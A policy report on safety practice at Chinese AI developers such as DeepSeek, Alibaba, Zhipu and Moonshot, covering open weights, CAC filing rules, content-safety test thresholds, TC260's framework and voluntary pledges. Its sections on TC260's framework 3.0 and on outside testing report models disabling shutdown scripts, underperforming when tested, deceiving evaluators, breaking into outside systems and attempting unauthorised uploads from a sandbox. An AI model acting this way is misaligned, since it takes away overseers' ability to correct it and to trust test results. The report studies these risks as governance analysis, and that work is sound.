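# Safety practices at Chinese frontier AI developers

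## The developers and the parts of a safety practice

China's frontier AI developers are the companies that train the country's most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Their safety practices are what they do to keep those models from causing harm and what they tell the public about that work. These practices matter well beyond China because anyone can download many of the models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

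### The developers

This report focuses on four developers: DeepSeek, in Hangzhou; the Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group; Zhipu, a Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad; and Moonshot, also in Beijing. The table, current as of 2 December 2026, also includes Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat.

| Company | Model family | Newest leading model | Weights | Ownership |
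|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (September 2026, updated 17 October) | Open | Began inside the hedge fund High-Flyer; outside investors since June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen4-Max (16 November 2026) | Closed | Publicly traded |
| Zhipu | GLM | GLM-5.4 (23 November 2026) | Promised, no date | Spun out of Tsinghua University; backers include Alibaba, Tencent and state entities |
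| Moonshot | Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open since early November | Startup; backers include Alibaba and Tencent |
| Tencent | Hunyuan (Hy) | Hy4 (November 2026) | Preview version open; full version promised | Publicly traded |

The table will soon be out of date. 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* on the financial news site Yicai, reported that Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5, a model about four times the size of its current base, in December. DeepSeek's entry is not quite a flagship. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as one of the company's smaller models, although DeepSeek claims that it beats the flagships of Moonshot and Zhipu on several tests. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) covers the October update.

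Three other companies play a smaller part. MiniMax is a startup of the same generation as Zhipu and Moonshot. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao models, and the search company Baidu makes the Ernie models.

Some of these companies have invested in their competitors. As of December 2025, Alibaba and Tencent had both put money into Zhipu and Moonshot, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, according to OhmyNews' Korean column *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Its newest investors include Tencent and two state-owned telephone carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) reported from company registration records. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) puts that round at about 100 billion yuan and says that a share listing is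 to follow. DeepSeek once answered to a single hedge fund but now has shareholders who expect a return, which bears on whether it keeps giving its models away. These reports do not show that any investor has influenced a decision about safety.

### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through the developer's own app or its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. Few developers also publish their training data and code, so most open-weight models are not "open source" in the strict sense.

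Not everyone who downloads such a model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* estimates that the full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Companies, governments and well-funded criminal groups can afford the hardware. The main safety concerns are that the developer cannot recall the weights after release and that anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards.

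Developers give away these expensive models largely for commercial reasons. They hope that many users will go on to buy their paid services, and their researchers gain standing in the international AI community. Once some companies released strong models under permissive licences, the rest came under pressure to follow. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Baidu, whose chief executive had been among the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models until the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025. The Chinese government has also encouraged open source since its national AI plan of 2017, though mostly by creating favourable conditions rather than by paying for particular models. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous.

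The pressures against open source are growing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China named two in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference. She wrote that larger models cost more to train, so their makers need more revenue, and that more capable models do more damage in the wrong hands. She still read President Xi Jinping's speech at the conference as a sign that China was not ready to abandon open source, in part because cheap open models make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

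The releases of autumn 2026 fit her description. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed and promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models. According to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, Alibaba had sold its Max models only through the API until August 2026, when it announced that it would open one, Qwen3.8-Max, for the first time. The closed release may therefore be closer to a return to habit than to the break with earlier Qwen flagships that Stan (2026) describes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Zhipu says that it will publish the weights of GLM-5.4 after further safety work. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* calls safety the "official argument" and describes a company that has won its users and now wants them to pay. Safety and revenue may both be motives, and either would explain the delay, so the delay alone cannot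 show which matters more.

### The word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists keep roughly apart. They usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, catastrophic misuse and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct. They use "security" to mean protecting computers, data or the state against attack. When *anquan* appears in the title of a rule or pledge, a translator has to pick one of the English words, and the choice can suggest that the text covers something it does not.

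In February 2024, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services. The document's title has circulated in English both as "Basic Safety Requirements" and as "Basic Security Requirements". The risks listed in its annex begin with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. A reader who knows the first English title may well expect tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Most of the listed risks concern content safety, which means the absence of illegal, politically forbidden or otherwise harmful output. Western developers also try to prevent some of this output, such as incitement to violence. But a Chinese company that reports passing an *anquan*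 assessment of this kind has shown little about the dangers that a Western developer's safety policy puts first.

Other terms also vary in meaning. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies observed in the DigiChina forum that "controllability" (可控), a common term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In his July 2026 speech, Xi used a narrower term, "loss of control" (失控), which she believed he had not used before about AI in particular. She still thought it unclear whether China's leaders meant the same thing by it as the international AI safety community does. It is safer to interpret a document by the harms it lists and what it requires a company to do about them than by the terms it uses.

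### From law to outside checks

A developer that wants to offer its model to the public in China has legal duties covering content restrictions, technical standards and registration. Meinhardt and colleagues note that these shape its work from the collection of training data onwards. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group judged in the DigiChina forum that China regulated the applications of AI closely but imposed only modest requirements on foundation models, the general models on which applications run.

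In addition to their legal duties, AI developers have made voluntary commitments. For example, companies from several countries made the Seoul commitments at an AI summit in May 2024, and Chinese companies signed the AIIA commitments through an industry alliance that December. Such commitments can be very general. A safety framework is a more specific, published policy in which a developer names severe risks, sets a threshold for each and states what it will do when a model reaches one. This lets outsiders compare a test result with what the company said it would do.

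A content safety test checks whether a model produces forbidden or harmful output. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether or not it would normally refuse. In one such evaluation, Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro problems from xdev-bench-hard, an internal set of cybersecurity tasks, and reported that the model solved 81% of them. Moonshot also published scores on two other cyber benchmarks, which ITHome reproduces. The model scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, compared with 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 20.7 on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4 for Astra.

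A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The familiar ones are refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and limits on access. Moonshot used a less familiar one on the same model by removing cybersecurity data from the training material. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, by the company's measurement, a version of the model without the restriction solved 90.5% of the xdev-bench-hard problems, so the restriction lowered the model's score by about nine and a half percentage points.

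The reduction is real but modest, since the released model still solves four problems in five. DeepSeek's October model scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can use that model instead. All of these figures come from Moonshot, which also wrote the test. The method does have one advantage for an open-weight model, which is that a skill the model never learned is missing from every copy until somebody trains it back in, whereas a filter on the developer's servers doesn't cover copies that run elsewhere.

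Next, the company decides how to release the model. It can keep the model closed, publish the weights at once, or stage the release, giving access in steps with open weights last so that tests and fixes can come first. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API in late October and published the weights twelve days later. Zhipu first gave GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its own services and opened the API on 2 December, as ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* reported. Zhipu has already published the weights of its previous flagship under its own licence, on the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3*.

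Outsiders can start testing a model as soon as they have access to it. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test Chinese models. In China, the testers include CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. Open weights make testing easier because testers don't need the developer's permission. Companies also test each other's models. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere sells competing models, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the result before relying on it.

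### Undone and undisclosed

Outsiders know only what a company publishes and what others can find out by testing its models. When a developer publishes no dangerous-capability results, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran no such tests, ran them and kept the results private, or shared the results only with a regulator.

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had kept training data for defensive cyber work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also said it had added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the technology blog TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), however, the company had so far published neither a technical report nor a model card, the short document in which developers usually describe a model and its tests. There are therefore no published measurements of this safety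 work to compare with Moonshot's two percentages. Alibaba may have tested the model, but nobody outside the company has seen those tests.

Developers sometimes publish safety results after a model's launch. DeepSeek published a technical report on its R1 model two days after the launch in January 2025. A later, peer-reviewed version came with a 12-page safety report, Meinhardt and colleagues note. Until then, DeepSeek had published no safety results for R1, though it may already have run safety tests. The later report does not fully settle whether DeepSeek tested the model before launch, because the tests could have taken place afterwards.

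Without seeing the training data, an outsider cannot confirm a company's published claim that it removed certain material, and can only test whether the finished model behaves as if it had. A statement that a Chinese developer "has not published" something describes the public record on a particular day, and it needs a date because new models arrive every few weeks.

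## What Chinese rules require of a model before it reaches the public

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first comply with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, issued these rules with six other departments in July 2023. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the text, then launched several major products once the rules took effect that August.

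### Assessment, filing and launch

The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model, test it and let its own staff use it without filing anything under these rules.

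If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. A general chatbot will talk about almost anything, and in practice the CAC applies this requirement to all the well-known ones. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, together with its list of blocked keywords, test questions and instructions for the people who label training data. Officials can test the model and ask for changes. If they accept the filing, the CAC adds the service to a public list.

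This procedure works more like a licence, since companies wait for the result before they open a service, although its Chinese name, *bei'an* (备案), suggests handing in a record. A company that only builds an app on another company's filed model goes through a lighter local registration.

Providers take on further duties at launch. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the matter to the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a mark that people can notice and hidden data in the file. A general rule on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, requires most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. It covers damage to networks, systems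 and data, such as a break-in or a leak, so a developer that discovered that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen would probably not have to report it under this rule.

The revised Cybersecurity Law does not fill that gap. Its new clause on AI, which Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported, mostly commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring risks.

### Weights without a service

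The measures regulate services, and uploading model weights is not obviously a service. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (in English, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) supports this reading. It defines a provider as an organisation or individual offering generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." This definition covers chatbots and APIs but does not mention downloads, though the "etc." leaves the CAC room to interpret it more broadly.

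Under this wording, a developer that only published weights would apparently not have to file, but a company that downloaded them and opened a chatbot to the Chinese public would. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot also run their own apps or APIs, so the distinction matters most for model versions available only as downloads.

The standard has rules for models that a provider installs on phones and other devices. Users must activate the models through official channels, a keyword filter on the device must check the output, and the provider must push security updates whenever the device is online. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them without any of these measures.

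### The national standard

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced the February 2024 requirements as the main reference for assessments. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its stated purpose is to support filing, registration and testing, and a company that ignores it has little else to show the CAC. Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

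An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or health | 50 |
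| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which needs to cover only the first two groups. It must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly.

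The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the provider samples it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the provider may not use that source. The provider samples again after collection and then filters the remaining data. To check the filtering, an assessor reads at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass. The provider must also obtain consent for personal information and mix foreign and domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, though the rules set no fixed ratio.

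In the main test of the finished model, at least 90% of its answers must contain none of the 31 risks. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random whose answers are judged by people and at least 1,000 whose answers are judged by software, and the model must reach 90% on both sets.

A separate test covers refusals. The provider writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the assessor draws at least 300 from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model therefore has to give acceptable answers to such questions and cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all, as some early Chinese chatbots tended to do.

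### How many failures a model may have

A model tested on the smallest samples the standard allows can pass even if people judge 100 of 1,000 answers unacceptable and software rejects another 100 of the answers it checks. The same model can also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse 15 of the 300 it should answer.

The pass marks apply to each sample as a whole, not to each risk, so a model can fail one subject completely and still pass. In a bank of 2,000 questions, only 50 need to concern the promotion of terrorism, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25, and to nothing else, would score 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch it either. Only 20 of the 500 questions in that bank need to concern terrorism, so about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and a model can fail to refuse 15 questions and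 still pass.

The failure rate should be far lower in ordinary conversation with a filed chatbot than in these tests, because test questions of this kind aim to provoke bad answers. The standard also measures the model's raw output, without the keyword filters or classifiers that a provider has to run on what users type in. However, people can run open-weight models without those filters.

### What the tests leave out

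The 31 risks do not include help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer. An assessor could count instructions for making a pathogen as a danger to health, or under the catch-all entry for illegal content. The training-data checks might also remove some of this material. But a provider can meet every minimum in the standard without writing any questions on either subject.

The larger gap is that GB/T 45654-2025 contains no dangerous-capability evaluation, so the assessor does not measure what the model could do without its refusals. This matters most once the weights are public. The standard's security provisions require providers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and to watch for malicious inputs. These measures protect the model from attackers but do little to show whether an attacker could use the model against someone else.

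The standard also does not require anyone to check for loss-of-control risks, such as a model deceiving its testers, resisting being switched off or breaking out of a test environment. CAICT runs its own tests, but these are not part of the filing process.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, has conceded that there are gaps even in areas the rules already cover. Wang said that gaps in regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails "urgently" needed filling, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The same report quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies on a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by the regulator.

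### Three versions of TC260's framework

The risks missing from the tests appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has revised every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. It catalogues risks and recommends responses for companies, regulators and users. Unlike the safety frameworks that developers publish, it does not set thresholds for a developer's own models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

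TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered weapons and loss of control. According to Geopolitechs' summary, its list of risks from applying AI included helping malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons. TC260 also wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Concordia AI judged at the time, in AI Safety in China, that the document gave substantial attention to frontier risks.

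Version 2.0 (September 2025) went further on both subjects. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new passage on losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 warned that extremists might obtain such knowledge through AI systems that look up information, and recommended keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training. Moonshot and Alibaba later applied the same method to cyberattacks. For loss of control, TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations and said that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

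According to Sheehan and Singer, the second version was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that defects in a base model would spread to everything built on it and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. Its proposed remedy was closer assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

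TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. It covers loss of control more concretely than the earlier versions, because by then there were incidents to describe. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. One box cites reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse after detecting that they were being tested, and broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology outruns their ability to foresee and control it.

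TC260 also discusses cyberattacks at much greater length. It describes attackers who need only give instructions in ordinary language, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that turn to hacking in pursuit of a legitimate goal. It acknowledges that users can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms of open-weight models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders cannot inspect their safety rules. OhmyNews reports that other additions include five grades of risk and controls for agents that cover identity, minimal permissions and human approval of risky actions.

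The same document lists foreign export controls on chips and threats to ideological security as AI risks, and it names innovation and development as the first priority. It contains both a serious account of loss of control and much ordinary Chinese policy, but it gives no guidance on how a developer should choose when the two conflict.

### The regulator in autumn 2026

CAC officials have themselves begun to speak about these dangers. On 1 September 2026, according to Outlook India, senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get around sandboxes (closed environments for testing software) and safety limits and attack real systems outside. On 10 September, AI Safety in China reported in a headline that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and risks where AI meets biology. The biological warning is more novel because the binding tests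 have no category for such risks. Outlook India's account of Wang's remarks covers only control and cyberattacks.

None of these statements obliges a developer to do anything. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described version 3.0 as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The firmest demands concern agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under these guidelines, developers should improve at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Outlook India calls these demands rules, while The Straits Times calls them guidelines. Neither account mentions a pass mark or a test for judging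 whether an agent is good enough.

In September 2026, Chinese authorities were drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 had already done some of the groundwork in a 90-page report on agents. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report identifies 11 security threats and deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the standard follows this report, it will probably address everyday failures of control first and deceptive frontier models only in part. Chinese diplomats also speak of faster research into a broader AI law. Separately, the government has taken up export controls on AI, whose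 effect on open weights is still debated.

### A substitute for company policies?

Few Chinese developers publish safety frameworks, perhaps partly because state regulation makes them unnecessary. A company can't rewrite the CAC's rules when a competitor gets ahead, as it can its own policy, and the delayed launches of 2023 showed that the regulator could keep products off the market. Schaefer of Trivium China also thinks Beijing is willing to slow model releases. Guidance can also lead to formal standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0 of its framework, and Sheehan and Singer write that labelling standards were in force within another nine months. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 was looking for organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks.

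The other view is that the rules mostly serve to control content. Sheehan and Singer call politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far and do not expect that to change. Other official priorities are consistent with their judgement. A large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control in a 2025 report but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, and China's arms control white paper discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but not with biological or cyber misuse, according to AI Safety in China.

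The second view is closer to the truth for the tests now in force. GB/T 45654-2025 resembles a safety framework in form: it lists risks and sets a threshold that a model must meet to pass. But these are the wrong risks for this purpose, and a developer can complete the whole process without anyone measuring what its model knows about pathogens or whether it can attack a network. The first view is right that the state can stop a launch, and if the CAC made launches depend on tests of dangerous capabilities, it could demand more than most voluntary policies do. The public would still learn little under the present system, because the CAC publishes the names of the services that pass but not their results.

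## The commitments Chinese developers have signed

Chinese AI developers have also made safety promises that no law requires. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all 16. Zhipu was the only Chinese company, and the others included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

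### What the Seoul commitments require

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, commits each company that signs to assess the risks of its most capable models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also say how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

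The company had to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It also agreed to a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting what a model can and cannot do.

The commitments leave companies considerable freedom. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It can withhold details from the public if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer whose models trail the leaders could argue that they don't cover it.

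The promise to stop is harder to keep for a developer of open-weight models such as Zhipu, because it cannot withdraw a model if a test gives a bad result a month after launch. It would need to be sure about the risk before release.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and the startup 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Nvidia and the Californian startup Magic joined at the same time, bringing the total to 20. The four newcomers had three days until the deadline for a framework. Singer had hoped the Paris summit would bring in many more Chinese companies, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent stayed out.

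### The AIIA commitments of December 2024

Most of the large Chinese developers signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which 17 companies endorsed on 24 December 2024. The alliance is an industry body that works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and 01.AI signed, and ByteDance took part through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. Moonshot was not among the 17. The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) translates some company names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest".

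The companies made six promises:

1. **Organisation.** Name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects and manage risk from development through to deployment.
2. **Testing.** Red-team models before releasing or updating them. For large models, give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.
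3. **Data.** Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control who can see it.
4. **Infrastructure.** Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, try to break into them regularly and prepare a response to incidents.
5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's capabilities, limits and risks.
6. **Research.** Study risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

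Nobody can penalise a company for breaking these promises, but CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references.

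In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of their work under the six headings. By January 2026, 22 had signed, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT also wants to use testing to check whether companies keep their commitments, but it notes in the same report that the industry has no authoritative common safety test and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. Until the industry has such a test, the check consists mostly of companies' own accounts.

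The pledge may still matter more in China than a voluntary promise would elsewhere. Singer points out that working groups of the same alliance drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that their recommendations later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably have expected some of the text to become law.

### The 2025 revision

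CAICT announced a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, formally issued the framework. The full text is on the cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) in Chinese and English.

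The new version has seven promises. The seventh covers international cooperation, public education and training. In the sixth, companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. That could cover help with weapons or cyberattacks, although the text mentions neither.

The 2025 version also dropped the request in the sixth promise that companies study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest the 2024 pledge came to addressing loss of control. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that the revision put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. That is true of misuse, but the revised text is weaker than the original on loss of control.

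Elmgren and colleagues also write that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commenting beneath their article calls this highly misleading. The reader says the document was a plan for later work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first set of promises.

CAICT's announcement names Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank as partners in the release, and no companies. Its opening paragraph attributes the pledge to the members of CnAISDA, whose founders were all universities, laboratories and think tanks, according to Concordia AI's list. CAICT does mention "signatory companies" that it will work with, but these could be the companies that signed in 2024. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had turned away from the commitments.

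### Pledges on AI agents

The newest pledges concern AI agents. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal information, and Baidu was among the companies involved, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

A broader commitment followed on 4 November 2026, when CAICT and 19 other organisations issued a self-discipline convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) names Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese video platform) among the founders. That list is partial, so it does not show whether DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot took part.

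The convention has eight measures. Several promote the technology more than they restrain it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists promises to connect different companies' agents and to speed up their use in industry. The part on safety is more specific than anything in the AIIA commitments. The convention's founders promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour and provide a circuit breaker that cuts in when something goes wrong. The dangers they name are agents exceeding their permissions, leaking private data and behaving out of control. Users are to keep the final say over important matters.

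The industry is thus making promises about loss of control again, but in the practical form of a circuit breaker, which stops an agent that is already misbehaving. The reported measures of the Wuzhen convention do not include the promise in the Seoul commitments to decide beforehand that some models are too dangerous to release.

### Clause by clause

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the original AIIA text. The 2025 revision left the first five points essentially as they were.

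| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | Define "realistic" risk baselines, with no rule on what they must cover |
| Promise to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By expert testers before a release or update, with priority for general abilities and uses such as healthcare and finance |
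| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and report on how it works in practice | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks, with no required document or deadline |
| Open-source safety | No specific clause; protect weights before release | Take "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, no penalty; explain what part outsiders play, if any | Voluntary, no penalty; CAICT collects companies' accounts |

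The difference in the first two rows matters most. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its new model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and that no safeguard would survive the release of the weights. The Seoul commitments would require a signatory that had set a sensible threshold to withhold the model. A company that had signed only the AIIA commitments, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have, could take whatever measures it thought appropriate, mention the risk in the documentation and publish the weights without clearly violating those commitments.

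The AIIA text is better than the Seoul text on open source, at least in that it has a clause on it. The Seoul text was written mainly with closed models in mind and gives little guidance on what a developer should do before releasing a model openly. But the AIIA clause relies on the word "appropriate", which is weak for a decision that nobody can reverse, and neither version of the Chinese pledge defines it.

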